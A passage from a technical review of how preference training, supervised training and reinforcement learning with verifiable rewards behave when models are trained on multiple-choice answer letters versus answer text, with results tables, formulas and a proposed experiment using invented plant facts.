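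This may do no harm in a lettered test. If "B" loses probability to " B" (with a leading space), a tester who compares only the four bare letters will still record B as long as "B" remains more probable than "A", "C" and "D". But the shift could change the answer the model writes. The theory also predicts that the preferred answer's probability will fall further when that answer is the rejected answer to other prompts, which happens constantly with letters.

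For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement:

> score = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the internal states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot is the inner product. A higher score means a greater risk that training lowers the preferred answer's probability. In experiments that trained three models on groups of 512 chat pairs, the preferred answers' log-probability always fell more or rose less in groups with higher scores.

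The formula gives every pair of answer letters a score of zero, if we leave out any token that marks the end of an answer. The model predicts "B" and "D" from the same state, so S⁺ and S⁻ are equal. The score therefore can't identify the riskiest letter pairs. "Carbon dioxide" over "carbon monoxide" also scores zero, because the model predicts both from the same two states. The score flags a short right answer paired with a longer wrong one, such as "oxygen" over "carbon dioxide" for the gas that plants give off, because the inner products between states are nearly always positive.

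Researchers disagree about whether near-identical answers are the main cause. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says the preferred answer is especially likely to lose probability when the two answers differ very little. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating two answers didn't predict this drop. However, they tested this on chat replies, which probably rarely differ by a single word, so the result is weak evidence about options like "carbon dioxide" and "carbon monoxide".

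### Changing the loss to protect the right answer

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early remedy called DPO-Positive. As Cho and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was in the reference model:

> new margin = m − λ × max(0, β × log (p_ref(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)))

In the "carbon monoxide" example, the right answer's probability fell from 0.45 to 0.19, so the penalty is λ × 0.086. If λ is 5, the margin drops from 0.18 to −0.25 and the loss is 0.82, higher than before training. The same is true for any λ above about 2.1. The penalty stops the right answer's probability from falling, but once it is back at 0.45, the loss is ordinary DPO again.

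Cho and colleagues tested several losses on a small artificial task with four prompts and four possible answers to each, like a set of four-option questions. Each prompt had one preference pair, and the other two answers never appeared in training. Under both DPO and DPO-Positive, some of these unseen answers became more probable. Similarly, training a model only to prefer "carbon dioxide" to "hydrogen" could make "oxygen" more probable, which is a reason to use all three distractors as rejected answers.

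They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion weights for 100 passes over a small set of chat preferences. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less probable. The preferred answers became more probable with DPO-Positive, and also with DPO when they added the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer.

Their own method limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can add to the margin. It replaces that answer's current probability with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities. With equal parts of each, cutting "hydrogen" from 0.02 to 0.002 adds only 0.06 to the margin instead of 0.23. On instruction-following tests, the 0.5-billion-weight model scored 27.2 with this method, 26.5 with DPO-Positive and 25.3 with DPO. A 7-billion-weight model scored 74.3, 72.5 and 72.7, respectively. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller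 differences may be chance.

Fodeh and colleagues instead add a supervised term only for tokens in the preferred answer that the model gives a low probability. They also choose the rejected answers differently, basing 60% of the pairs on the model's mistakes on separate validation data and the rest on confusions that experts identified. For the gas question, the rejected answer would more likely be "oxygen" than "hydrogen". On a benchmark of scientific text, their method improved scores for labels and links by 11.6% relative to supervised training alone. Because they changed both the pairs and the loss, this figure doesn't show how much the extra term contributed.

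### Does the right answer end up ranked higher?

Preference training may not even improve the ranking. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested in 2024 scored below 60% on common human preference datasets. They also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At the lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

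This happens because the loss measures change from the reference. To reverse a wrong ranking, training has to bring the loss on that pair down to:

> −log σ(β × log (p_ref(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)))

For the letters A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the threshold is 0.687, barely below the starting value of 0.693, so a tiny improvement is enough. If the right answer is instead a long phrase whose log-probability is 20 nats lower than that of a short distractor, the threshold is 0.13, which may take a lot of training to reach. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

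Letter pairs therefore have an advantage here, because a letter's probability doesn't depend on the length of the option. The low accuracies are harder to apply to exam questions, because the models are now old and raters often disagree about chat replies, whereas an exam question has one keyed answer. Answer length was also part of the problem, since dividing by length raised four models' scores on one collection from 40–42% to 53–54%.

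### Training on whole answers for factual accuracy

Despite these problems, DPO on full texts can reduce factual errors. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used an earlier generation of models to write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split each text into separate claims.

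They scored the claims in two ways. One was to check each claim against Wikipedia. The other was to turn the claim into a question, sample 20 answers from a model and use the share that matched the most common answer as the score. In every pair of texts for the same prompt, the text with the higher average score was the preferred output. This gave up to 45 pairs per person and 15 per medical question.

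The test used people and conditions that were not in the training set. These are the average numbers of right and wrong facts per answer for Llama-2-7B:

| Training | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, scored by agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

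Human checks of the older Llama-1-7B supported the automatic scores. After training on preference pairs scored against Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers.

Training on one set of people can't have taught the model many facts about a different set. The model more likely learned to make claims it had good grounds for and to leave out guesses. That is useful in an open answer, but on a multiple-choice test the model has to pick an answer even when it would be guessing.

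The experiment also doesn't show that pushing down the worse texts was necessary, because the supervised model learned from all the sampled texts, including the least accurate ones. A fairer comparison would have trained that model only on the best text for each prompt.

### A recent test with answer labels

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised training and DPO on the same data. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps on a mixture of seven tasks. Two of these were CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, on which the model chooses a lettered option, so the preference pairs were apparently letter pairs:

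| Measure | Before training | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 78.2% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 79.6% | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, calibration error | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.172 |
| HellaSwag, calibration error | 0.182 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Both kinds of training made the model more accurate, with supervised training about 2 points ahead. The difference in calibration is much larger, and the formula from Chen and colleagues may explain why. Suppose the model can choose correctly between two options at most 60% of the time. The supervised loss is lowest when the model's confidence is 60%. If the reference model gave the two options equal odds, DPO with β at 0.1 would multiply those odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, giving a confidence of about 98%.

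Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes confidence less reliable, but on these two benchmarks calibration error was lower after DPO than before any training, and confidence separated right from wrong answers at least as well as before. On this evidence, DPO improves an overconfident model's calibration much less than supervised training does, but doesn't make it worse on lettered questions.

No published study appears to have compared letter pairs with text pairs directly. Such a comparison would need the same questions, visible options and distractors in both conditions. It would also need to test several values of β, because the margin adds up changes over many tokens for text pairs but usually comes from a single token for letter pairs.

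## Does letter training carry over to questions without options?

Training only on multiple-choice questions seems to improve multiple-choice answers and little else. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested the same questions with and without options. After multiple-choice training, their model's accuracy rose by over 5 percentage points when the options were shown, but did not rise when the model had to answer without them.

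### One question in four formats

Liu and colleagues started with 80,694 questions from six English and Chinese benchmarks, including MMLU, and kept 11,842 that worked in four formats. Besides its multiple-choice version, the gas question would have these:

- **True/false:** "Plants take in carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. Is this correct?"
- **Fill-in-the-blank:** "The gas that plants take in for photosynthesis is ____."
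- **Open:** "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?"

Each format had three wordings, and a model counted as solving a question in that format if it answered at least two wordings correctly. Liu and colleagues trained on 9,476 of the questions and tested on the other 2,366, keeping all versions of a question in the same set. A few test questions may still have a near-copy in the training set, because one of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, reuses questions from MMLU.

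They report the share of questions a model solves in at least one format and the share it solves in all four. They measure robustness by dividing the second share by the first. For example, a model that solves 80% of the questions in at least one format and 20% in all four has a robustness of 25%.

They fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, in several ways. One copy saw every training question in all four formats. Two others saw 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. The 30% were either a random choice or the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. A control copy saw only multiple-choice versions, repeated until it had as many examples as the 30% copies, about 54,000. These are the results in per cent:

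| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Open | Any format | All four | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| 30% in all formats, random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 30% in all formats, targeted | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
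| Every question in all formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 |

Multiple-choice training added about 130 correct multiple-choice answers on the test set, but the share of correct open answers stayed the same. The 2-point fall on fill-in-the-blank questions could be partly due to chance, since the table gives one training run per row.

Liu and colleagues also say that multiple-choice training can reduce robustness, but their robustness score fell from 15.8% to 14.8% only because its denominator, the questions solved in at least one format, grew. The share of questions solved in all four formats didn't change.

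The any-format share is a weak measure because a model that guessed on every true/false question would get about half of them right. Full mixed-format training raised the any-format share by 15.5 points, and true/false accuracy alone rose by 14.9. The fill-in-the-blank and open-question columns are more informative because a model can't do well on those formats by guessing.

### What the mixed formats added

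Both 30% copies had the same number of examples as the control copy, so the amount of training doesn't explain their 4-point lead on open questions. The variety of formats probably explains it. But the mixed copies were trained on true/false judgments as well as writing answers, so this isn't a comparison of letters with answer text. Liu and colleagues didn't train a copy on open questions alone.

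They also don't print the outputs that the control copy learned to produce. Their rewriting prompt stores each multiple-choice answer as a letter, and their screening prompt includes an instruction to end the response with a letter. The control copy therefore probably learned to produce a letter, but its training outputs could also have included the option's text or some reasoning.

Rewriting a random 10% of the training questions (about 950) into all four formats raised the share of questions solved in all four from 12.1% to 16.2%, more than half of the gain from rewriting every training question. So few questions are unlikely to contain the facts needed for the test. More likely, the model learned to answer without options using facts it already had, or learned to write the kind of answer that the judge models accept. These two explanations are hard to separate without examining the answers.

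Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. It answered 6.7% of the questions correctly in all four formats before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.4% after full mixed-format training. For this model, choosing questions by how much accuracy varied between formats had no clear advantage over choosing them at random. With 30% of the questions in all formats, random choice gave 13.0% and targeted choice gave 11.9%.

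The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats before fine-tuning, more than the 9-billion-weight model did after full mixed-format training. Mixed-format training raised this to 31.1%. No copy of the larger model was trained only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether a larger model would carry over more of what it gains from training on letters.

The changes were much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks outside the six benchmarks. GLM4-9B's accuracy on open questions rose from 23.4% to 24.6% with full mixed-format training and fell to 22.3% with multiple-choice training only. Differences of about a point are weak evidence, but they suggest that most of the 7.6-point gain on open questions in the main test depended on the kind of questions used in training.

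The main test also uses a favourable selection of questions. Liu and colleagues removed about 85% of the original questions, many of them because they depended on their options. If multiple-choice training fails to improve open answers to the remaining questions, it is unlikely to do better on the removed ones.

### How much of a benchmark gain is practice?

If letter training improves only lettered answers, practice with the format should account for much of the rise in benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 models without chat training that ranged from 70 million to 70 billion weights. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones because developers had begun adding question-and-answer material to the initial training by then.

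The newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older models pretrained with the same amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, and the gap nearly disappeared. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, often rising from chance level to well above it.

The fine-tuning probably didn't teach the older models the facts they were missing. Its questions came from the training sets of other benchmarks, and *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that these questions focus on reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge.

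Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the test format. In the cloze format, newer models had no significant advantage on the harder part of ARC or on HellaSwag. When the researchers turned both benchmarks into lettered questions, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, and fine-tuning on the multiple-choice set removed that lead. Cloze scoring also removed the lead on MMLU. The researchers conclude that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

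This conclusion is well supported for models of that period, though the cloze evidence is weaker than it looks. Cloze tests can greatly underrate strong models, so two groups with similar scores may still differ in knowledge. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only one of two groups of older models, then removed it by fine-tuning both.

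Practice also lets smaller models beat guessing on MMLU. Without fine-tuning, models began to do so at about 10²² calculations of initial training, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M. If a small model's score climbs from 25% to 40% after a developer trains it on letters, the gain may therefore reflect knowledge the model already had.

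### Choosing a fact and stating it

A model can pick an answer by elimination when it knows too little to produce it, so practice isn't the whole explanation. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) hypothesizes that models can learn strategies like elimination from a fairly small training set, but can't learn new facts from it unless the training and test questions overlap a good deal.

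In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for this difference by tracking 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, across 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. Each fact appeared in six formats, including multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They counted a fact as known in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6.

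If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that could give a fact, such as the capital of France, in one format should also give it in any other format it had learned to use. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that tested this. For a version with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

Facts carried over much more often from formats that require the model to write the answer than from formats that ask it to choose or judge. When a fact first appeared in a writing format, it was also available in the target format in 40% to 90% of cases. For facts that first appeared in a choosing or judging format, the range was 3% to 42%, excluding true/false as a target. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge of a fact than writing it.

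They also searched four other models for small groups of internal components that a model needs for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the group for a country's official language in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but by no more than 8% in other formats. Letter training could in principle strengthen only the components used for choosing among options.

However, the search was designed to find components with this property, so it shows that separate components exist but doesn't rule out shared ones. The groups for multiple choice and true/false were harder to isolate than those for written answers. The models learned all the facts in ordinary training, so neither analysis tests what happens when a developer trains a model on a fact using answer letters. Elhelo and colleagues leave the effect of the training format to future work.

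### Teaching a model something new

To test whether letter training can teach a fact, a researcher has to use facts that the model can't already know. Several studies have used such facts, but they trained models on statements, documents or open questions.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They taught between 20 and 4,000 facts through direct question-answer pairs, longer conversations, encyclopedia-style articles, reasoning problems or role-play. Question-answer pairs were among the most effective formats and articles among the least. In a separate test, models fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024 answered only 11% of the questions about them correctly. Models seem to answer questions best when they have learned the facts from questions. This favours training on answer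 text if people will later ask questions without options, although none of the five formats was multiple choice.

Varied training examples also help. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement of a fact with training on restatements of the fact, question-answer pairs about it and its implications. Models trained on the varied examples did better on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others.

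Some knowledge learned as text carries over to multiple choice. In *FictionalQA* (2025), training on fictional documents alone raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them, and larger models gained more. But in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), researchers trained models on sentences about celebrities that gave a description first and the name second. The models could then name the person from the description almost perfectly in open questions, but seemed to have lost the knowledge when the same questions came with options. A low score on lettered questions after text training therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the fact.

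Training can also fail to carry over when the aim is to remove knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests four methods for making a model forget facts, including one based on DPO, and finds that their success depends heavily on question format. A model that seems to have forgotten a fact when asked in one format may still recall it in another.

The closest work to teaching through options comes from mathematics. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected open-ended problems that a model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. They rewrote each problem with four options, with ten options, or with part of the answer filled in, as in "1__" for 101. The model then attempted these easier versions, and the team fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

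After this training, the model solved 11.1% of the original open problems when it had practised with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with partly filled answers. Training with visible options can therefore improve answers to open questions, at least when the model reasons and writes out the answer's value. The team required the value instead of the letter because they expected this to carry over better, but they report no comparison with letters.

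The gains may partly come from memorization, since the model was tested on the same problems it was trained on and the training target included the value. Lucky guesses may explain why training with four options worked least well. Before training, the model got 33.8% of the four-option problems right. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't solve a problem, it solved only about 12% of them, and nearly two thirds of its right answers were luck. Much of the reasoning it learned from would then have been wrong.

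### How to separate the fact from the format

None of these studies taught a model new facts using only answer letters as targets and then tested it on those facts with questions that had no options. The experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. It could use 1,000 invented plants, each storing one of 40 real metals in its leaves. A typical question would be "Which metal does the velmora plant store?", with nickel as the answer.

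Every metal should be the right answer for 25 plants and appear equally often as a distractor, so that the model gains nothing by learning which metals are common. The main groups would then be:

| Group | What the model reads | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Question with four metals | (B) |
| Text, options visible | Question with four metals | nickel |
| Text, options hidden | Question alone | nickel |
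| Practice only | Questions with four metals, about other plants | (B) |

The first two groups differ only in the target, and the two text groups differ only in whether the prompt includes the options. The practice group is trained to answer with letters, but its training data doesn't cover the plants in the test. Its score on open questions would show how often a model names the right metal by chance, which should be about 2.5%.

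The options need a new order each time a question is repeated. Otherwise the letter group could lower its loss by memorizing "velmora, B" without learning anything about nickel. The distractors also need to change each time, because the model could otherwise learn to reject the same three wrong metals instead of learning the right one. When both change, nickel is the only option that appears with velmora every time, so the model has to connect the two in some form to choose reliably. The open test would then show whether the model can also produce the word "nickel".

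Before learning about the plants, all groups should practise every test format on ordinary facts until their scores stop rising, following the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Otherwise, a group might fail the open test only because it is used to answering with letters. A little of this practice should continue during the main training for the same reason.

The groups also need equal numbers of examples and updates. Training still won't be equally strong, because the losses differ, so each group should have its own step size, tuned on separate facts. The loss should cover only the target, because including the prompt would also train the letter group to predict the words "nickel" and "zinc".

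Every group would then take lettered, cloze, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open tests in new wordings. Suppose that on open questions the practice group scores 3%, the letter group 28% and the group trained on text with visible options 78%. Relative to the practice group, the letter group would have gained 25 points and the text group 75, so training on letters would have improved the model's ability to state the answer by a third as much. If the letter group scored 95% on the lettered test but 3% on the open one, it would have learned only to pick the right metal from the options, not to name it when none are shown.

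A second version could teach one model all the facts, a random half by letter and the rest by text. The model's practice with each format would then be the same for both halves, so any difference between them on open questions would come from how it learned each fact. However, the text examples might help the model state facts it learned by letter, so this version would be a better test of mixed training than of letter training alone.

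Tests with invented facts can't measure how much of a gain on real exam questions comes from practice with the format. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how-to instructions, offers two checks for this. The first, which Bunn and colleagues also used, is to fine-tune earlier and later versions of a model in the same way. A gain that came mainly from format should appear in the earlier versions too. The second is to train on only a few topics. If all the training questions were about biology, practice with letters should still help on history questions, but newly learned biology facts should not.

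With 1,000 facts per group, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a large difference would be easy to see. Repeating each run with a different random seed would help more than adding facts. The experiment should also include models of several sizes, because a small model that can't yet match letters to texts may learn nothing about velmora from the letter B.

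## What changes when the letter earns a reward in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward for a correct letter applies to the whole response, whereas supervised letter training targets a single token. The model reasons in its own words and ends with a letter, which a program compares with the answer key. Training then makes the letter and the hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it more or less likely, whether that reasoning is sound, flawed or unrelated to the choice.

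### How the reward reaches the reasoning

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, use GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same question. A response earns a reward r of 1 if its answer matches the key and its format is right, and 0 otherwise. With G responses, the advantage of response i is:

> advantage = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / standard deviation of r₁ … r_G

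Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose one response to the gas question states that plants build sugar from carbon dioxide, and answers B. Another states that plants breathe like animals and need oxygen, becomes incoherent, and also answers B. Both get the same advantage, so training reinforces both lines of reasoning equally.

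If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, can't use a question until the model happens to produce the right answer. The model will do this fairly often if it only needs the right letter.

### Eight guesses at a four-option question

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question it can't answer, each with a one in four chance of ending in the right letter. On average, two attempts earn the reward. With exactly two, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each lucky attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.7, whatever its reasoning. These are the possible outcomes:

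| Right letters out of eight | Chance if the model guesses | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | none | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 31% | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 21% | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 or more | 11% | +1.0 or less | −1.0 or lower |

A model that knows nothing about the subject therefore still gets a training signal from nine questions in ten.

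Blind guessing mostly adds noise, which makes training less efficient. If the letter has no connection with the reasoning, a bad argument will come with a lucky guess on some questions and an unlucky guess on more of them. Because the advantages in each group add up to zero, the resulting updates cancel on average.

Shortcuts don't cancel in this way. Suppose half the attempts eliminate nitrogen and hydrogen and then pick one of the other two gases. These attempts are right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guesses, so training steadily reinforces elimination.

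Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put both effects into one formula. (This is a different team from the one that built preference pairs from MMLU.)

> chance of the right letter after flawed reasoning = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model prefers the right option for a bad reason, such as distractors that are easy to dismiss. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the chance is 0.43 with four options and 0.35 with ten. With four options and distractors good enough to halve s, it falls to 0.28, so improving the distractors can help more than adding new ones.

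### Higher scores without seeing the evidence

A letter reward can raise accuracy even when the model lacks the information it needs to answer. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, on questions about videos of simulated collisions. On 105 test questions, its accuracy without the video rose from 17.1% before training to 27.6% after. With the video, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

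The starting score of 17.1% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the untrained model may often have given no usable letter when it had no video. The answer key is another possible cause. When a question had several correct options, the program that prepared the data kept only the last one, so D was the keyed letter for 52% of the 300 questions in the original test set. If D was also overrepresented in the training key, the reward favoured D. Always answering D would score 26.7% on the 105 questions, which all had a single correct option.

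After this training, the same model's scores on questions about real videos fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on one set and from 62.1% to 36.9% on another. Adding real-video questions to the training data cut these losses to 1.0 and 2.3 points. A smaller model from the same family improved on both sets, so letter rewards don't always lower these scores.

Sadhu and Cooper also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, using new questions with one correct option each. They ran each method for 1,200 updates with each of three random seeds. The reinforcement-trained models scored 3.9 points lower than the supervised ones, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.4. The models were asked for only the answer, so they had little chance to benefit from better reasoning. Without reasoning, supervised training has the simpler task because it gives the model the right letter every time, while in reinforcement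 learning the model has to produce that letter itself before it can be rewarded.

### How many options, and how good?

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the options on 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by deleting distractors at random, trained a separate copy of each model on each version, and tested every copy on every version. The models wrote eight responses per question, as in the example above. The advantage formula was slightly different, comparing each response with the average of the other seven without dividing by the standard deviation, so a lucky attempt in a group with two right letters gets about +0.9 instead of +1.7. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

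| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, 2-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, 10-option test | Qwen2-7B, 2-option test | Qwen2-7B, 4-option test | Qwen2-7B, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 50.1 |

On each test in the table, the model trained with the same number of options as the test scored best. If lucky guesses were the main problem, the model trained with ten options should have scored best on every test. Average scores across all five tests varied little with the number of options in training, from 63.1% to 66.1% for Llama and from 57.2% to 59.2% for Qwen2.

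The mismatch also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Two-option training raised its two-option score by 4.3 points and its ten-option score by only 0.3, while ten-option training raised its two-option score by 1.9 points and its ten-option score by 5.3. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the number of choices. They also found that models trained with two options chose A and B far too often on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. Those models had never earned a reward for any letter from C to J. The mismatch is therefore at least partly a more specific problem, a new letter or position bias that the training created.

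Training on a mixture of all five option counts removes the need to know the test format in advance. Llama trained this way scored 66.0% on average, almost the same as with the best single option count. Qwen2 scored 58.8%, compared with 59.2% with the best single option count.

Guo and colleagues then kept two options and varied the quality of the one distractor. They asked a model each question eight times and measured a distractor's strength as the share of wrong answers that went to it. For the gas question, oxygen would probably be the strongest distractor and hydrogen one of the weakest. These are the accuracies on the ten-option test, when each model's own errors determined the strength:

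| The one distractor in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Weak distractors clearly hurt results. Choosing the strongest distractor added less than a point over choosing one at random, which is within the margin of error for 1,413 test questions. The study therefore supports avoiding weak distractors more than it supports searching for the strongest one.

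With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly in all eight attempts, and their responses became shorter. Questions with eight correct attempts provide no signal, so the harm may come less from false rewards than from the models having less to learn from.

### Rewriting the distractors

A model can also write its own distractors. Guo and colleagues' method proposes new wrong options, tests whether they attract the model, and replaces the weakest ones over seven rounds. A separate check removes options that mean the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". In the gas question, it would need to remove "CO2". Without this check, about 4% of a sample of 5,000 medical questions might have had two correct answers.

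They trained on about 10,000 medical exam questions and compared the new distractors with the original options and with three ways of turning the questions into open ones. These are average accuracies over five medical benchmarks:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
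| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten by a model as open questions | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| New distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The paper's reported gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are over the untrained models, but the gains over training with the original options are only 1.7 and 2.5 points. A check with three training runs doesn't settle whether these smaller gains are reliable, because its scores for training with the original options (39.3% and 48.6%) match the untrained models' scores in the main results. However, the new method's average varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so the improvement is probably real.

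The distractors the models wrote for themselves worked about as well as those from larger models. Writing and testing them took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

### Letters, full answers or open questions

Other developers have avoided rewarding lucky letters by not using the multiple-choice format. According to Guo and colleagues, the makers of two 2025 reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking, either discarded multiple-choice questions or made them open-ended. This account is second-hand, and for Seed-Thinking, Guo and colleagues cite a report on a different model, Seed1.5-VL, instead of *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025).

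Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, once with the multiple-choice items intact and once with their options removed. The average score over seven benchmarks was 55.7% with the mixed formats and 56.9% with open questions alone. They attribute the difference to removing the advantage of guessing, but the evidence for any difference is thin. More than half of the gain comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems in which each problem counts for 2.5 points. The model trained on open questions scored 65% there and the other model 60%, a gap of about two problems. On the other six benchmarks, the model trained on open questions scored higher on three and lower on three, and its average was 0.6 points higher.

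Still, training without options did not reduce accuracy on lettered tests such as MMLU, where the score rose from 73.2% to 74.6%. In the medical experiment, training without options did about as well as training with the original options, or slightly better, although most of the tests were multiple choice. In supervised experiments, by contrast, training on answer text looked much worse than training on letters when each model took the test in its own format. A model that reasons before it answers seems to depend less on practice with options.

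A second experiment by Akter and colleagues comes close to a direct test of letters against text. The questions were mostly multiple choice with visible options, and only the required answer changed:

| Required answer | General benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 51.0% | 63.4% | 54.5% |
| Letter and text | 49.2% | 63.6% | 53.3% |

Requiring only the letter gave higher scores than requiring the letter and text on six of the seven benchmarks. But this difference may be due more to the grading than to the training target. The program compared the whole answer with the key, character by character, so letter-plus-text training gave no reward to some correct choices because of their wording. For example, if the key is "(A) Sky is blue", a model that writes "(A) the sky is generally blue most times" earns nothing. Grading only the letter in the longer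 answers would have separated the effect of the grading from that of the target.

Multiple-choice questions can be poor training material for other reasons. When Akter and colleagues trained a model only on MMLU's training questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 69.8% on MMLU and from 48.3% to 22.0% on a mathematics benchmark. Training only on multiple-choice questions written by models raised the mathematics score to 54.2%. Both sets used the same format, so the content or difficulty of the questions must matter a great deal.

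### Turning preferences into a choice between A and B

Some developers have done the opposite and added options to tasks that had none. A good poem or a tactful reply has no answer key, so a program can't grade it. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned about 20,000 existing preference pairs into questions about which of two responses, A or B, is better. The model reasons about the two responses and gives a letter, which a simple rule can check.

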